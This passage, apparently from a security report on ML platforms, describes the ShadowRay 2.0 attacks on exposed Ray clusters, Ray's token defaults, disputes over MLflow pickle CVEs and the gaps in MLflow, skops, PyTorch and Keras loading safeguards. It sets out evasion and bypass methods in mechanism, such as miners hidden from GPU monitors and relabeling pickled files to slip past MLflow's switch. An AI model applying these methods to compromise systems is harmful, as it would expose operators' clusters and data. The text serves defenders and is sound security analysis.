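In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a new campaign that Oligo had discovered in early November 2025. They thought it might have been running since September 2024. The attackers still submitted jobs through the open interface, but they made much more use of Ray's own features.

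To find victims, the attackers sent jobs to many addresses. Each job made the machine that ran it contact a server the attackers could watch, which showed them which clusters accepted jobs. They then submitted larger jobs. If one failed, they could read the error message in the job's history and adjust the next attempt. One program listed every working machine in the cluster and used an ordinary Ray scheduling option to run the attackers' code on each. Compromised clusters also sent jobs to other open Ray dashboards. The campaign could therefore spread within and between clusters without exploiting a coding mistake in Ray.

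The attackers tried to avoid notice by using only about 60% of a cluster's processors and giving their programs the names of normal system processes. On one cluster, a miner was using the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computing in machine learning, while Ray's dashboard showed them as idle.

Lumelsky and Elbaz describe one compromised cluster with more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers could reach a shared drive holding 240 GB of source code, models and datasets. They also stole database credentials and used some machines to flood other websites with traffic.

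Account closures hardly slowed the attackers. They distributed their programs through GitLab until GitLab removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz's article gives two counts of Ray servers exposed to the internet, one of more than 200,000 and another of more than 230,000. Neither is a count of victims, because some of the servers were *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to observe attacks, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The size of the increase since 2024 is also unclear, because the article puts the earlier number at "a few thousand" but describes the growth as tenfold, which would imply at least 20,000 servers in 2024. Oligo also has a commercial interest in the threat, but the details of the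 attacks are more convincing than the totals because they come from programs and job histories that its researchers examined.

Attackers were still using this route in November 2026. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) covers a group that installed cryptocurrency miners through an exposed Ray job agent. The group altered the NVIDIA library that reports GPU activity so the mining would not show up.

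### Ray adds a token

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication, about two years after Anyscale had promised a login. The *token* is a secret piece of text that every machine in the cluster and every user's program must have. Ray checks it on each request, including most messages between its own components, and rejects any without it. This also protects the cloudpickle route, which a login on the job interface alone would not have protected.

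Saglam's 2025 announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, said that token authentication would initially be "opt-out", which normally means on unless the user turns it off. It was in fact off by default, which led to another CVE. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*, a stranger with network access could still run code on version 2.52.0 unless the operator had turned on token authentication. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates the severity 9.3 and credits Jonathan Leitschuh with the discovery.

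The default changed in stages:

| Ray version | Date | Local cluster started from a Python script | Cluster started with `ray start --head` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Until November 2025 | No token available | No token available |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | From 26 November 2025 | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.59 | 2 October 2026 | On, and Ray creates the token | On if the machine already has a token, otherwise off with a warning |
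| 2.61 | Documentation in development, November 2026 | On, and Ray creates the token | On, and Ray refuses to start without a token |

Version 2.59 therefore protects a new user's laptop automatically, but it leaves a shared cluster open if the person setting it up doesn't create a token first. Shared clusters most need protection because other machines must be able to reach them.

According to Ray's documentation, every machine and every user's program needs the same token. The developers might have left these clusters until last because an upgrade that suddenly required the token would disconnect anything without it. In 2.59, a machine joining a protected cluster can't connect unless the operator changes a setting, because by default it ignores its own copy of the token. In 2.61, Ray's tool for launching clusters on rented machines will distribute the token itself. Operators will still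 be able to turn authentication off, but Ray will then log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

Many users will take time to benefit from the new defaults. In October 2026, pepy.tech's *ray* page showed that the eight most downloaded versions of the previous quarter, ranging from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0, accounted for just over half of all downloads. All eight support the token but leave it off by default. Downloads are not the same as running clusters, and 2.59 had only just come out, but the figures suggest that many operators will have to turn on the token themselves.

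### What a login leaves unsolved

Attackers can often get past a login by stealing a credential. Ray's token increases this risk because it never expires and is stored as plain text in a file in the user's home directory. If the connection isn't encrypted, someone who can observe the network traffic can also copy the token.

A malicious model could use the token much as the model in JFrog's main attack used saved registry credentials. If the data scientist loads the model on a laptop that holds the token and can reach the company's cluster, the model's code can read the file and submit a job. Ray will accept the job because the token is correct, and the firewall won't block the request because it comes from a machine that is allowed access. The same attack could work through the unescaped MLflow card in JupyterLab if the notebook runs on that laptop.

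Everyone shares one token, so Ray can't use it to tell users apart. If an employee leaves, the operator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone else. According to Ray's documentation, Ray 2.55 and later can instead use Kubernetes' role-based access control, which lets a company grant and withdraw access for individual users.

Individual accounts can introduce their own bugs, such as one JFrog found in Mage AI, a pipeline tool whose web interface includes a command line for the server. Mage marked a request as valid if its login token was valid, before checking the user's role. If an administrator had deleted the user, there was no role to check, and the request remained valid. Deleting an account therefore let its former user run any command on the server, even if they had never had permission to use the command line, until their token expired, by default 30 days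 after its creation.

JFrog also found that a user who could only view a project in ZenML Cloud, a hosted pipeline service, could become its administrator. The user created a role in their own organisation and set it to apply to the victim's server. ZenML accepted this because it did not check whether the server belonged to that organisation. In Weave, a tool for tracking language-model applications, an ordinary user could read a file containing other users' access keys, perhaps including an administrator's.

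Developers can fix mistakes like these, and ZenML did so promptly. But fixing the login doesn't protect against harmful jobs submitted by people who are supposed to have access. A data scientist's training script may include a compromised Python package, or a colleague with a valid account may want to copy another team's data.

Ray can run several jobs on the same cluster, but it doesn't try to isolate them from each other or give developers different permissions within one. Its documentation recommends separate clusters for work that needs to stay apart, and describes token authentication as an addition to network controls, not a replacement for them. If the taxi-fare team shares a cluster with the payments team, a hostile package in the taxi-fare script may be able to read the payments team's data, even if everyone has logged in correctly.

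## Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

JFrog and HiddenLayer agree that MLflow can run code when it loads a pickled model, but disagree on whether that deserves a CVE. In December 2024, JFrog wrote that a library doesn't need a CVE for running code when it loads a model in pickle or another unsafe format, because there is "really nothing to fix". Six months earlier, HiddenLayer had published eight CVEs for this behaviour in MLflow. In September 2026, it published another because MLflow imports any loader module a model specifies, and again named no fixed version.

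### The case for each practice

JFrog accepts CVEs for some flaws in model loading, such as the one it reported in H2O's binary models, which H2O.ai could fix while keeping the format. It objects only to CVEs for formats that allow code by design. The best argument for its position is based on how scanners work.

A vulnerability scanner typically compares the version of each installed program with a database of affected versions. If the database lists every version of MLflow, the scanner raises an alarm on every machine that has MLflow, even if the team using the machine, such as the taxi-fare team, only loads models it trained itself. Upgrading doesn't clear the alarm, so the administrator has to stop using MLflow or set the scanner to ignore the entry. An administrator who gets used to ignoring MLflow alarms may miss one for a bug that an upgrade would fix, such as the upload bug that let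 one user overwrite another team's model.

On the other hand, many people think of a model as data and will never read Python's warning about pickle. A CVE lists the danger in the tools that administrators already check. It can also prompt developers to act. According to SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE*, MLflow introduced a setting to block pickle in response to earlier advisories about code execution. SecureLayer7 is an outside security firm, and MLflow's developers may have had other reasons too.

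That setting suggests "nothing to fix" is true of pickle but too broad for MLflow. Nobody can make pickle safe without restricting what it stores, but MLflow's developers can choose whether to open pickled files by default and how clearly to warn people. JFrog also wrote that the danger "is – or should be! – well-known", conceding that some users don't know about it.

A CVE without a fix would be more useful if it listed what administrators can do instead of upgrading. HiddenLayer's CVEs don't do this well. The official description of the September 2026 CVE, which Lutra Security reproduces, is a single sentence stating that a malicious model can run code in version 0.0.1 or newer. It includes no advice to check where models come from or to load them in isolation.

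### Who may assign a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern these decisions. A CNA is an organisation that the programme has authorised to assign CVEs within an agreed scope. Many are software suppliers, but research firms, national security teams and bounty sites can also be CNAs. HiddenLayer is a CNA and assigned the September 2026 CVE to a weakness that its own researcher had found. The rules allow this, although HiddenLayer sells AI security products and so has an interest in the result.

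If someone has already made a flaw public, the process works like this:

1. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE.
2. If it declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a *Root* decides whether a vulnerability exists.
3. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct another CNA to assign the CVE, within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

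If the flaw is not yet public and the first CNA thinks there is no vulnerability, the person asking for a CVE has to go through the programme's dispute process.

A supplier can therefore delay a CVE but can't veto it. Under the rules, other CNAs should agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, but no matching rule applies when the supplier decides that it doesn't. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign the CVE anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

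CNAs should also assign CVEs "whether or not a Fix is available", so the lack of a fix isn't a sufficient reason to withhold a CVE. JFrog would instead need to argue that running code from a pickled model isn't a vulnerability.

These rules took effect on 25 August 2026, the same day HiddenLayer reserved the identifier for its latest MLflow CVE. Rule changes don't apply to existing CVEs, so these don't settle whether the 2024 CVEs were correct. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, version 3.0 was in force in June 2024, and version 4.0 replaced it that August.

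### Documented behaviour

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that lets an attacker violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The CERT Coordination Center applied the same distinction to Keras models. MLflow's explicit policy, in its source code, is that it will import the module a model specifies. Many users' implicit policy is that loading a model only prepares it to make predictions. A malicious model violates only the implicit policy, so the definition permits HiddenLayer's CVE but does not require it.

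CNAs differ in how much weight they give users' assumptions. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation assigns CVEs for the Erlang programming language and related software, and its *CVE criteria* require a flaw to violate "the intended security model". MLflow's documented import of a loader module would probably not get a CVE under that test.

The CVE Program's most specific guidance on documentation concerns default settings. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it is poorly documented, has surprising effects on security or lets an attacker exploit the product directly. They may decide it is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. This is the best support in the rules for JFrog's position, but it leaves the decision to CNAs and depends on how widely the danger is known.

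MLflow's pickle setting makes that guidance more relevant. Before the setting existed, several of MLflow's loaders worked by opening pickled files. Now opening them is also a default that the developers could change, so a CNA could more easily call it an insecure default. Similarly, Ray's developers added a login token but left it off by default, and Ray received a CVE for that default.

Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, as MLflow does with pickle. If that functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. It is debatable which case applies to pickle, because a restricted reader is secure but many custom models don't work with it. When a CNA is unsure, it should assign separate CVEs, which favours HiddenLayer's approach. However, the rule applies only after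 someone has decided that there is a vulnerability.

The CVE programme also lets a CNA decide that an old design has become a vulnerability because attitudes have changed. Its rules cite a CVE for sending data over a network as plain text, which people once considered normal. Opening a stranger's pickle file by default could likewise come to count as a vulnerability, even if the code stays the same.

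### What "disputed" means

Anyone who disagrees with a CVE may dispute it, after trying to resolve the matter with the people involved. If a CNA marks the record as disputed, it must explain why, and members of the CVE Program must show both the label and the explanation wherever they display the record. A disputed CVE stays in the catalogue, and the label does not mean that the objection is correct. A CNA that concludes there is no vulnerability can reject the record instead.

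The "disputed" label could suit MLflow's unfixable entries, with an explanation that MLflow runs code from models by design, that no update is coming, and that users should load only models they trust. But many scanners ignored the disputed CVE for Ray's missing login, so labeling MLflow's entries this way could keep users from seeing the warning.

### What the projects tell users

The fullest statement of a developer's position is Apache Spark's *Spark ML Model Security*, which describes loading a model as "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code" and compares it to running a program downloaded from the internet. It makes the user or the organisation deploying the model responsible for security. Frameworks can add safeguards, but they can't guarantee that a stranger's model is safe. Apache's developers apply the same principle to scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

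The developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch have taken much the same position. PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, for files that a user doesn't trust. Unlike code execution from an ordinary pickled model, a flaw that bypasses this mode breaks a promise to users.

The developers of BentoML, a tool for packaging and serving models, list in their security policy which reports they will reject. The policy excludes pickle vulnerabilities in two of BentoML's internal services. Researchers may disagree with this exclusion, but they can read it before they submit a report.

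MLflow's *Security Policy* doesn't mention model loading. The developers clearly know about the danger, since their documentation mentions pickle's risks. But a researcher who finds another loader that opens pickled files can't tell from the policy whether the developers would treat it as a vulnerability. This leaves much of the decision to outside CNAs such as HiddenLayer. A short statement like Apache's would warn users and give CNAs a clear position to consider.

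MLflow's policy is much clearer about how to report a flaw. It asks for private reports through GitHub and says that reports submitted through bounty platforms such as huntr will be closed automatically "without review". The developers blame an "excessive volume of low-quality, AI-generated reports", including duplicates and claims that nobody could reproduce.

Huntr's own list of MLflow reports, *mlflow / mlflow*, offers some support for this complaint, since at least three entries from April 2026 concern the same web-request header. The Apache Software Foundation (ASF), which oversees Spark, has also stopped accepting reports from huntr. In *huntr.com discontinued*, ASF explains that most reports it receives from any source now involve AI tools, but that those from huntr seemed especially "sloppy".

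Refusing these reports may mean missing some that are worth reading. The April entries also include a report, labelled critical, of code execution through MLflow's PyFunc loader. It is marked as a duplicate, so someone had apparently reported the problem earlier. The report concerns the same part of MLflow as the weakness that HiddenLayer published in September, though it may not describe the same weakness.

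The refusal also doesn't prevent huntr from issuing CVEs. In its *Participation Guidelines*, huntr promises to respect maintainers' judgment that a flaw doesn't merit a CVE, but reserves the right to overrule them in some cases. NVD received *CVE-2026-4137* (2026), about MLflow's loose directory permissions, from huntr on 18 May 2026, after MLflow had adopted its policy. The original report may be older, and MLflow's developers fixed the flaw, so this isn't evidence that huntr overruled them.

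### The 2024 entries in the databases

Most administrators see a CVE through a scanner, which may rely on any of several databases. These databases have handled HiddenLayer's 2024 entries differently.

Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024), which covers the LightGBM flavor, listed every version from 1.23.0 onward as affected and stated under "How to fix?" that there was no fixed version. This is accurate, but it produces the permanent alarm described above.

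OSV collects records from several sources, so it can list the same CVE more than once. In November 2026, OSV's *Vulnerability Database* had three records for the TensorFlow flavor, from GitHub, the PyPI advisory database and Bitnami, which packages open-source software. All three were marked "No fix available".

On 4 May 2026, OSV withdrew *CVE-2024-37053* (2024), its own record for one of the two scikit-learn CVEs. It gave no reason, but the cause may well be technical. OSV creates such records by automatically converting official CVE data. In March 2026 a developer, jess-lowe (2026), proposed a separate field for version ranges that the converter couldn't resolve. The withdrawn record has only an unresolved range, which starts at 1.1.0 and has no end, so it was of little use to a scanner that looks for versions in the normal field. GitHub also had a record for the same CVE. Nothing in the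 withdrawn record suggests that MLflow's developers had fixed the problem or that anyone had decided the CVE was a mistake.

New PyPI advisories for the old CVEs appeared on 7 July 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1643* (2026), for the other scikit-learn CVE, and *PYSEC-2026-1647* (2026), for malicious Recipes, were published less than a second apart, which suggests a bulk import. Eight days earlier, the database had added *PYSEC-2026-416* (2026), for a 2023 MLflow flaw unrelated to loading models. The new advisories therefore look like an effort to fill gaps in the database rather than a response to new evidence about pickle.

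The import also copied old version limits. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1663*, for the pmdarima flavor, refers to GitHub's advisory and repeats its limit of 2.14.1. GitHub's advisory for the PyTorch flavor, *GHSA-wf7f-8fxf-xfxc* (2024), has a limit of 3.4.0.

GitHub's staff published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times the usual monthly number, and still couldn't keep up, according to *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*.

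The table shows what a scanner would report about MLflow 3.11.0 if it used only one of these records.

| Record | Weakness | Versions listed as affected | Result for 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk, LightGBM entry | Pickled LightGBM models | 1.23.0 onward | Alarm, with no fix |
| OSV, CVE-2024-37053 | Pickled scikit-learn models | Record withdrawn | No alarm |
| OSV, PYSEC-2026-1643 | Pickled scikit-learn models | 1.1.0 to 2.14.1 | No alarm |
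| OSV, GHSA-wf7f-8fxf-xfxc | Pickled PyTorch models | 0.5.0 to 3.4.0 | No alarm |
| Lutra Security, CVE-2026-79721 | Loader module supplied with the model | 0.0.1 onward | Alarm, with no fix |

Version 3.11.0 still loads pickled models by default, so the absence of the three alerts is misleading. The Recipes advisory wrongly ends its range of affected versions at 2.14.1, so a scanner would treat later releases such as 2.22.4 as safe even though they still include Recipes. MLflow removed the feature in version 3.0, which the advisory could list as the fix.

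### Counting MLflow's CVEs against Jenkins's

JFrog's comparison of MLflow (15 critical and 23 high-severity CVEs in two years) with Jenkins (2 and 9) is hard to check. When JFrog repeated the figures for critical CVEs in November 2024, it attributed them to public research and its own investigation but did not list the individual CVEs.

HiddenLayer's 2024 entries all score 8.8, and "critical" starts at 9.0, so they can't account for the difference in critical CVEs, but they could account for much of the difference in high-severity ones. HiddenLayer published ten MLflow CVEs that June, including those for Recipes and Projects. If JFrog counted all ten, removing them would leave MLflow with 13 high-severity entries, compared with 9 for Jenkins.

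The number of entries also depends on how a CNA divides up a weakness. HiddenLayer split unsafe loading into eight CVEs, but another CNA might have assigned one to the whole group, or none. An entry's column can also depend on whose severity score is used. JFrog rated the two Recipe scripting flaws high, but some other databases list them as critical.

The count also leaves out many inherent weaknesses. MLflow has imported loader modules since version 0.0.1, but this had no CVE until September 2026, when MLflow's total rose by one without any change in the software. HiddenLayer's entries also omit MLflow's DSPy loader. Jenkins is designed to run build scripts its users supply, and a CVE count doesn't measure the danger of running them either.

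Some ordinary bugs are also missing from the CVE list. JFrog says the flaw that let a ZenML Cloud user become an administrator received no CVE because it was in a hosted service. The current CVE rules don't allow a flaw to be excluded for that reason alone. JFrog also gives no CVE number for the PyTorch flaw that let a model overwrite files when loaded in the restricted mode.

A count of MLflow vulnerabilities therefore mixes some inherent weaknesses with many implementation bugs and omits some of each. The count also varies between sources. The catalogue *mlflow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* had 61 entries in May 2026, while Radical Notion's *mlflow Vulnerabilities* had 79 in July. New CVEs may account for part of the difference.

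JFrog's figures are still reasonable evidence that researchers were finding more critical flaws in MLflow than in Jenkins. Comparing how dangerous the two designs are would require sorting the CVE entries by whether the flaw could be fixed without removing the feature, and adding the inherent weaknesses that never received a CVE.

A platform's CVE count doesn't show how often it is attacked. Radical Notion found a public exploit for 51 of MLflow's 79 CVEs, but none of the 79 was in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Attackers used Ray's missing login to take over hundreds of clusters, yet it adds only one disputed CVE to the count.

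## What software updates can change

Developers have used three kinds of update to deal with models and datasets that run code by design. They can add a *code-execution switch*, a setting that makes a platform refuse models or files that would run supplied code. They can also introduce a storage format that holds less, or choose a safer default for people who never change the settings. All three also block code from colleagues, because a loader can't reliably distinguish it from an attacker's.

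### MLflow's switch against pickle

MLflow's first switch was `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`, an environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on). If an administrator sets it to `false`, MLflow should stop with an error when it tries to load a pickled model.

Each MLflow flavor has its own loading code, so the developers had to add a check to every flavor that might unpickle something, and they missed several. In MLflow's source code, the scikit-learn loader reads the storage format from the `MLmodel` file and stops before opening the model if the format is pickle or cloudpickle and the switch is `false`.

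| Loader | Problem | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| PyFunc | The switch was ineffective | 3.11.1 |
| DSPy | The loader allowed pickle without checking the switch | After 3.12.0 |
| statsmodels (statistical models) | The loader didn't check the switch | 3.15.0 |
| PaddlePaddle (neural networks) | The loader didn't check the switch | 3.17.0 |
| PyTorch exported graphs | MLflow didn't inspect the pickled parts of the file | 3.17.0 |
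| PyTorch pickled models | MLflow imported a module named by the model before checking the switch | 3.18.0 |

The PyFunc entry comes from *pypi mlflow 3.11.1*, which is a copy of that version's release notes. The last three entries come from Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*, which reproduces the notes for later versions.

The statsmodels gap is the best documented. According to SecureLayer7, the flavor opened models with a function that calls pickle. In the firm's demonstration, the `MLmodel` file specifies `mlflow.statsmodels` as the loader and a pickled file as the model. `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model` ran the command in the pickled file even with the switch set to `false`. *WS-2026-0057* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's database, describes the same gap and fix. SecureLayer7 credits the discovery to B-Step62, a frequent contributor in MLflow's release notes, so the project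 may well have found the gap itself.

The switch did not cover the statsmodels flavor, and this could affect even a team that had never saved a statsmodels model. Whoever writes the `MLmodel` file chooses the loader, so an attacker could bypass the switch by labeling any pickled file as a statsmodels model, provided the statsmodels library was installed on the team's prediction server.

The evidence for the DSPy gap is weaker. It comes from *MLflow DSPy Pickle Deserialization Bypass*, a demonstration on Hugging Face that cites an MLflow advisory and a code change. The gap affected models saved with the option `use_dspy_model_save=True`, which MLflow's documentation recommends as the way to avoid pickle in DSPy. A team that followed this advice and turned pickle off could therefore still have been exposed.

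MLflow still pickles SHAP explainers, and its documentation tells users to load them only from trusted sources. The newer switch described below prevents them from loading, so an administrator who wants to block pickle has to give up saved explainers.

A pickled PyTorch model in MLflow can specify which Python module should unpickle it. The last gap in the table existed because MLflow imported that module before checking the switch. If an attacker had supplied the module, its code could run before MLflow refused the model.

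The missing and misplaced checks are implementation vulnerabilities. An administrator who sets the switch to `false` has already given up pickled models, and fixing the checks removes no functionality for other users. But even with every check in place, the switch blocked only pickle, so it could not stop the loader-module weakness that HiddenLayer published in September 2026, which doesn't involve pickle.

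### The wider switch in version 3.18.0

MLflow 3.18.0, released on 4 November 2026, introduced `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`. When it is `false`, MLflow refuses to load:

- any model through `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model`, including models served with the `mlflow models serve` command or run on Spark
- a model saved with pickle or cloudpickle
- a model that comes with a code directory
- a Models From Code script
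- a model stored in a directory where Python looks for modules, such as the current directory, because a name in the model could make Python import the model's own files
- a model for Hugging Face's Transformers library that has a custom architecture or component
- a model for LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, if its saved settings specify classes to create

These refusals extend well beyond pickle and even cover Models From Code, which MLflow recommends as the pickle-free option for LangChain and custom Python models.

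Suppose the taxi-fare team saves its model in a pickle-free format and sets the switch to `false`. A colleague can still load the model with `mlflow.sklearn.load_model`, but the team can't serve it with `mlflow models serve` because that command uses the generic PyFunc route. The team would have to write its own prediction server or leave the switch on `true` for serving. The switch is easier to use on a machine that examines outside models, where refusing to load a model doesn't interrupt a service.

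The switch can also affect saving, because MLflow normally loads a model during the save to work out which packages it needs. If the switch blocks that load, MLflow prints a warning and saves the model with only the default package list. The model may then fail on another machine because a package is missing, unless the author listed the packages by hand.

The switch defaults to `true`, which allows everything. The reason is backward compatibility, according to MLflow's documentation. A default of `false` would break every deployment that uses the PyFunc route, so the developers could hardly have chosen it for an ordinary release. Because the default is `true`, upgrading to 3.18.0 does not by itself protect anyone from a malicious model.

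The older variable still works but blocks only pickle and cloudpickle. An administrator who turned pickle off before upgrading has to set the new variable as well. Like any environment variable, the new one affects only the programs that run with it, so setting it on the MLflow server does not protect a data scientist who loads a model on a laptop.

### Databricks' exemption

On Databricks' own platform, MLflow skips most of these checks. It always loads PyFunc models, pickled models, code directories, Models From Code and models in Python's search directories, whatever the administrator has chosen. The exception is pickled evaluation results, which MLflow still refuses if either variable is `false`.

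According to the documentation, this is because Databricks keeps models in managed storage that protects them from unauthorised changes. If that protection holds, an attacker can't insert code into a stored model.

Protected storage is a good defence against someone overwriting a colleague's model, but it doesn't help when the model contained harmful code from the start. If a data scientist downloads a malicious model from Hugging Face and saves it in the company's registry, both actions are authorised, and the storage will preserve the file unchanged.

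Protected storage doesn't cover the copy that MLflow downloads before loading a model. Before version 3.11.0, loose directory permissions could let another user change that copy, and NVD named Databricks as an example of an especially exposed platform.

The exemption makes commercial sense because Databricks' customers depend on PyFunc to serve their models. Leaving the switch off by default but making it work for customers who turn it on would be less risky. As it is, an administrator who sets the variable on Databricks could easily believe that it blocks pickled models there.

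### skops and its list of trusted types

A code-execution switch is only practical if users have another way to save their models. For scikit-learn, MLflow offers skops, a library that stores models without pickle. According to Digregorio and colleagues, a skops file is a zip archive containing a JSON description of the model as a tree of objects. Skops checks the type of every object before creating any of them. It creates the objects only if each type is on skops's list of trusted types or the user has approved it.

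Suppose the taxi-fare model consists of a standard scaling step, a decision tree and the company's own step for converting addresses into zones. Unlike cloudpickle, skops stores the name of the company's step but not its code, so the prediction server must already have the code. Someone also has to approve the step's type. Some models can't use skops because it doesn't support custom functions or classes defined inside other functions. When saving fails for this reason, MLflow's error message suggests going back to cloudpickle.

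According to skops' *Changelog*, version 0.15 stopped trusting the object that holds a scikit-learn decision tree. skops checks that the object has the right type but doesn't check the numbers inside it. A malicious file could therefore refer to a part of the tree that doesn't exist, which could crash scikit-learn during prediction. A crash is much less serious than running an attacker's code, but users of ordinary tree models now have to approve a type most will never have heard of, and some will probably get used to approving whatever skops lists.

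MLflow's use of skops has a more serious weakness. In source code from before version 3.18.0, MLflow reads the list of approved types from the `MLmodel` file and passes it to skops, so whoever saves a model approves its types for everyone who loads it. This is convenient for a team sharing its own models, but an attacker who creates a model can also write its list.

HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) showed that a skops file can run code if the person loading it approves all the unknown types in it. An attacker could presumably get the same result in MLflow by adding those types to the model's own list of approved types. MLflow's documentation doesn't list such models among those the new switch blocks. Until the developers clarify this, it is safest to read the list in a stranger's `MLmodel` file before loading the model, even if it is in skops format.

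MLflow could fix this without giving up skops or custom types, by taking the list from the person or server loading the model.

### PyTorch's restricted loader and exported graphs

PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, still reads pickle files. It accepts only *tensors* (the grids of numbers that hold a neural network's trained values), simple types such as numbers and text, and a short list of PyTorch functions.

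Under the restriction, a file can no longer supply the whole model, so the user has to create the network from code and then load the numbers into it. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, the user now has to trust the code instead of the file. This is much safer if the network is a standard one from an installed library, but it helps very little if the user has to download the code from the same stranger who supplied the numbers.

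MLflow's pickle-free option for PyTorch, called pt2, keeps the structure and the numbers together. It runs the model on an example input, records the computing operations and stores them as a graph. Users lose several things:

- They must provide an example input, and the model can accept only tensors.
- Models in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format, don't work with it.
- The model has to run on the same device as when it was saved. If the taxi-fare team trains a network on a graphics processor, it can't load the saved file on a prediction server that has only ordinary processors.

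PyTorch's function for reading pt2 files unpickles some parts with the restricted mode turned off, although MLflow's documentation calls the format pickle-free. When the code-execution switch is `false`, MLflow therefore checks every record in the file first and refuses the model if the restricted mode would reject any of them. This check requires PyTorch 2.10 or later because the restricted mode has known vulnerabilities in earlier versions.

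One of those earlier vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`, a setting many users had chosen because they didn't trust the file. The vulnerability affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, and the developers fixed it in 2.6.

### When a project promises safe loading

PyTorch's developers could fix CVE-2025-32434 without changing the purpose of the restricted mode. When a project promises that loading is safe, any file that is unsafe to load exposes an implementation vulnerability. A safer format therefore replaces a permanent weakness with a series of bugs that developers can fix.

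skops has had several. Digregorio and colleagues found two cases in which it checked one thing and then used another. In CVE-2025-54412, skops checked the full name of a function, including the module it supposedly came from. It then ignored the module and looked up the last part of the name in Python's `operator` module. An attacker could give a harmless-looking full name that led to a function able to call any other function. In CVE-2025-54413, skops checked an object's type but not which of its attributes the file asked for, and an attacker could follow a chain of attributes to Python's most powerful functions. The developers fixed both in version 0.12.0 by making the check cover what the loader really used.

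Later versions fixed similar mistakes. Before 0.15, a file could make skops call a function from the numerical library NumPy, even though skops had reported nothing untrusted in the file. The same release fixed `skops update`, which converts old files and had approved every type in them. HiddenLayer had warned about this tool in June 2024. The command was accidentally missing from version 0.11 until 0.17, which must have limited how many people could encounter the problem.

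Formats that don't depend on pickle can have more traditional bugs too. The file-overwriting flaw that JFrog found in PyTorch involved TorchScript models. A malicious one might overwrite an important system file, or replace a legitimate pickled model with one that runs the attacker's code the next time someone loads it. MLeap, a library for running trained models outside Spark, had a flaw in how it unpacked zip archives (CVE-2023-5245). A file name in the archive could include instructions to move up through the directories, and MLeap followed them without checking where the file would end up. MLflow's developers fixed a similar mistake in their archive code in version 3.11.1. A program can reject such paths and still open every legitimate archive.

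Keras shows what happens when the people responsible disagree about whether they made a promise. Its `safe_mode` setting, which is on by default, blocks the layers of arbitrary Python code described in the first section. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it:

1. A model's JSON description could list an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, including one that starts other programs. Keras 3.9 restricted models to a short list of modules.
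2. A model could use Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off while it was loading. The developers then restricted which objects a model could use from those modules.
3. Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for models in its older HDF5 format and gave no warning.

When the researchers reported the third problem, Google's security team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary and conceded that the name was perhaps poor. It added that Keras's developers might disagree. The developers did disagree, and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3. The flaw was assigned CVE-2025-9905.

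Google's position was at least consistent, since safe mode carries no guarantee if it is only a precaution, but users can't be expected to know that. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that words such as "safe" made them more confident in a setting than the evidence justified. I think Keras's developers made the better decision, but if they had agreed with Google, they should have renamed the setting.

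### Safer defaults

Hugging Face restricted and then removed dataset scripts in its Datasets library. These scripts typically downloaded a dataset's files, read them and arranged them into rows. Version 2.20.0 stopped running them by default and required users to opt in with `trust_remote_code=True`. Version 4.0.0, released in July 2025, removed support for the scripts, along with that option.

Hugging Face could remove the scripts because a dataset rarely needs code once it has been prepared. The taxi records can be stored as a table in a standard format that many programs can read, such as CSV or Parquet. The dataset's author has to do the conversion, and anyone who needs an unconverted dataset has to keep an older version of the library. A custom model is harder to convert because its code is part of how it makes predictions. MLflow's developers could drop Recipes because users had other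 ways to run a pipeline.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` has used the restricted mode by default, though the caller can still turn it off. The new default protects people who don't know about the setting, but the caller is often another library. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flair, a text-processing library that turned the mode off because its models use functions the mode does not allow. Anyone who loads one of these models through Flair gets the old behaviour without having chosen it.

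In February 2026, HiddenLayer published CVE-2026-3071 for a Flair loading function that does this. Flair's developers may be able to fix it and still load their models, because PyTorch lets a program add specific functions to the permitted list. They would have to identify the functions their models need and make sure none is dangerous. Siddiq and colleagues found that few projects had adopted PyTorch's restricted mode or the `trust_remote_code` setting in Transformers, which they attributed to compatibility concerns.

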